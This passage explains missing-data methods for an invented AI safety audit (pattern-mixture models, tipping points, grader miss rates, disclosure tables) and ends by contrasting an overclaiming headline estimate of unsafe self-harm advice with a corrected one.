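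The multiple can vary between groups. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* studied a survey in which some people had no HIV test result. One version of the analysis made the same adjustment for all of them, and another varied the adjustment by what they had said about their HIV status. An auditor who couldn't grade part B could similarly assume a higher multiple for deleted chats than for chats from users who opted out.

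Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates*, used a method that takes some of its information from known traits. It predicts the outcome from traits such as age and education, and then compares the average prediction for respondents with the average for everyone else. It multiplies this gap by

(*φ* + (1 − *φ*)*c*) / (*φc* + 1 − *φ*)

to estimate how far the outcome itself differs, measured on an underlying continuous scale. Here *c* is the correlation between prediction and outcome among respondents. The analyst chooses *φ*, which is 0 if responding depends only on the known traits and 1 if it depends only on the outcome. When *c* is 0.5, the multiplier runs from 0.5 to 2. When *c* is 0.1, it runs from 0.1 to 10.

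Andridge applied this method to the Facebook and Household Pulse surveys. Its intervals contained the official vaccination rate in every round, while the surveys' own intervals contained it only twice. The method also correctly indicated that both surveys overestimated the rate.

The method will probably work less well for a safety audit. Age and education predicted vaccination moderately well, but account details are unlikely to predict a rare failure. Like the R-indicator, the method also relies on differences in users' traits to detect bias. If users of every age and country deleted their failed conversations equally often, it would find hardly any bias, whatever the value of *φ*.

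An auditor can instead ask how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the verdict. Medical researchers call the point where the conclusion changes the *tipping point*. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, a guide to incomplete patient questionnaires, describes how to find it by assuming steadily worse values for the missing answers until the conclusion changes.

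Suppose the company had promised that fewer than 40 conversations in 100,000 would contain the failure. The range of 17 to 35 supports that promise. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows when the upper end would reach 40. The last row covers the earlier scenario in which the company erased a million of part B's conversations before grading.

| Assumption | Value in the audit | Tipping point |
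|---|---|---|
| Part D's failure rate, per 100,000 | At most 30 | 84 |
| Failure rate for part C's zero-retention customers, per 100,000 | 10 | About 100 |
| Share of part B's failures that the grader catches | 100% | 77% |
| Failure rate for erased conversations in part B, per 100,000 | 60 | About 600 |

*Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) warns against judging a tipping point by its size alone. Part D would have a failure rate of 84 per 100,000 only if about three quarters of its conversations concerned health or relationships, compared with 5% in part C. That is unlikely unless companion apps dominate the traffic. A rate of 600 for the erased conversations is nearly twice what the auditor would expect if users had deleted half of all failed conversations.

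The grader is the weakest point. It could easily miss a quarter of part B's failures if people there refer to self-harm indirectly, and nobody is allowed to read those conversations to check. But the auditor has 20 complaints from users who had opted out or deleted the chat. If a person confirms that all 20 describe real failures and the grader flags every one, the grader probably catches at least 83% of failures like these. Failures that nobody complained about may be harder to spot.

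Several assumptions can also be slightly wrong at the same time. If part D failed at 50 per 100,000, the grader caught 90% of part B's failures, and the erased conversations failed at 333, the upper end of the range would be about 41, even though none of these values reaches its own tipping point.

The verdict also depends on the limit. If the company had promised a rate below 30, part A's interval of 14 to 27 would seem to confirm that it kept the promise, but the range for the whole assistant would be inconclusive. The auditor should therefore set the limit before seeing any results.

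### What the audit report must disclose

STROBE, a reporting guideline for observational studies in medicine, recommends that authors state how much data is missing, why, and how they handled it. Researchers often do less. *Analytical methods used in estimating the prevalence of HIV/AIDS*, a review of surveys with missing test results, found that only a quarter of the included studies ran a sensitivity analysis. A safety audit should disclose at least the following.

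| Item | In the invented audit |
|---|---|
| Population, unit and dates | All 100 million conversations in one named week, counted by conversation |
| Coverage | The readable log holds 50%; the graded samples represent 84% |
| Exclusions, with sizes and reasons | The full inventory, including 6 million zero-retention conversations and 10 million on other companies' clouds |
| Selection | The random seed, the strata and the weights: 250 in part A, 1,000 in part B and 140 in part C |
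| Failures found, and who confirmed them | The count for each part, with a note that only software saw part B's conversations |
| Grader errors | False alarms and missed failures in tests, reported separately for each part |
| Assumed rates | 5 to 30 per 100,000 for part D; 10 for part C's zero-retention customers |
| The range, with its two sources separated | 24.5 to 27 from the assumption about part D; 17 to 35 after adding sampling error |
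| Tipping points | The full table, with the auditor's view of how plausible each value is |
| Completeness checks | Results of the comparison with server totals, including the lost day in Brazil |
| Limits set by the company | Refused requests, redactions and any counts that the auditor could not check |

The sentence that most people will read is the headline result. Here is one that claims too much:

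> "Our analysis of 50 million conversations shows that the assistant gives unsafe advice about self-harm in only 0.02% of conversations (95% interval: 0.014% to 0.027%)."

The auditor read 200,000 conversations, not 50 million. The rate and interval describe part A, but the sentence applies them to the whole assistant. The word "only" is also a judgement, since 0.02% of 100 million conversations is 20,000 failures a week. A corrected version is longer:

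> "We estimate that between 17 and 35 of every 100,000 conversations with the assistant that week contained unsafe advice about self-harm. This range is based on random samples representing 84% of its traffic and assumed failure rates for the other 16%. If our software missed a quarter of the failures among users who had opted out, used temporary chats or deleted conversations, the upper figure would be about 41."
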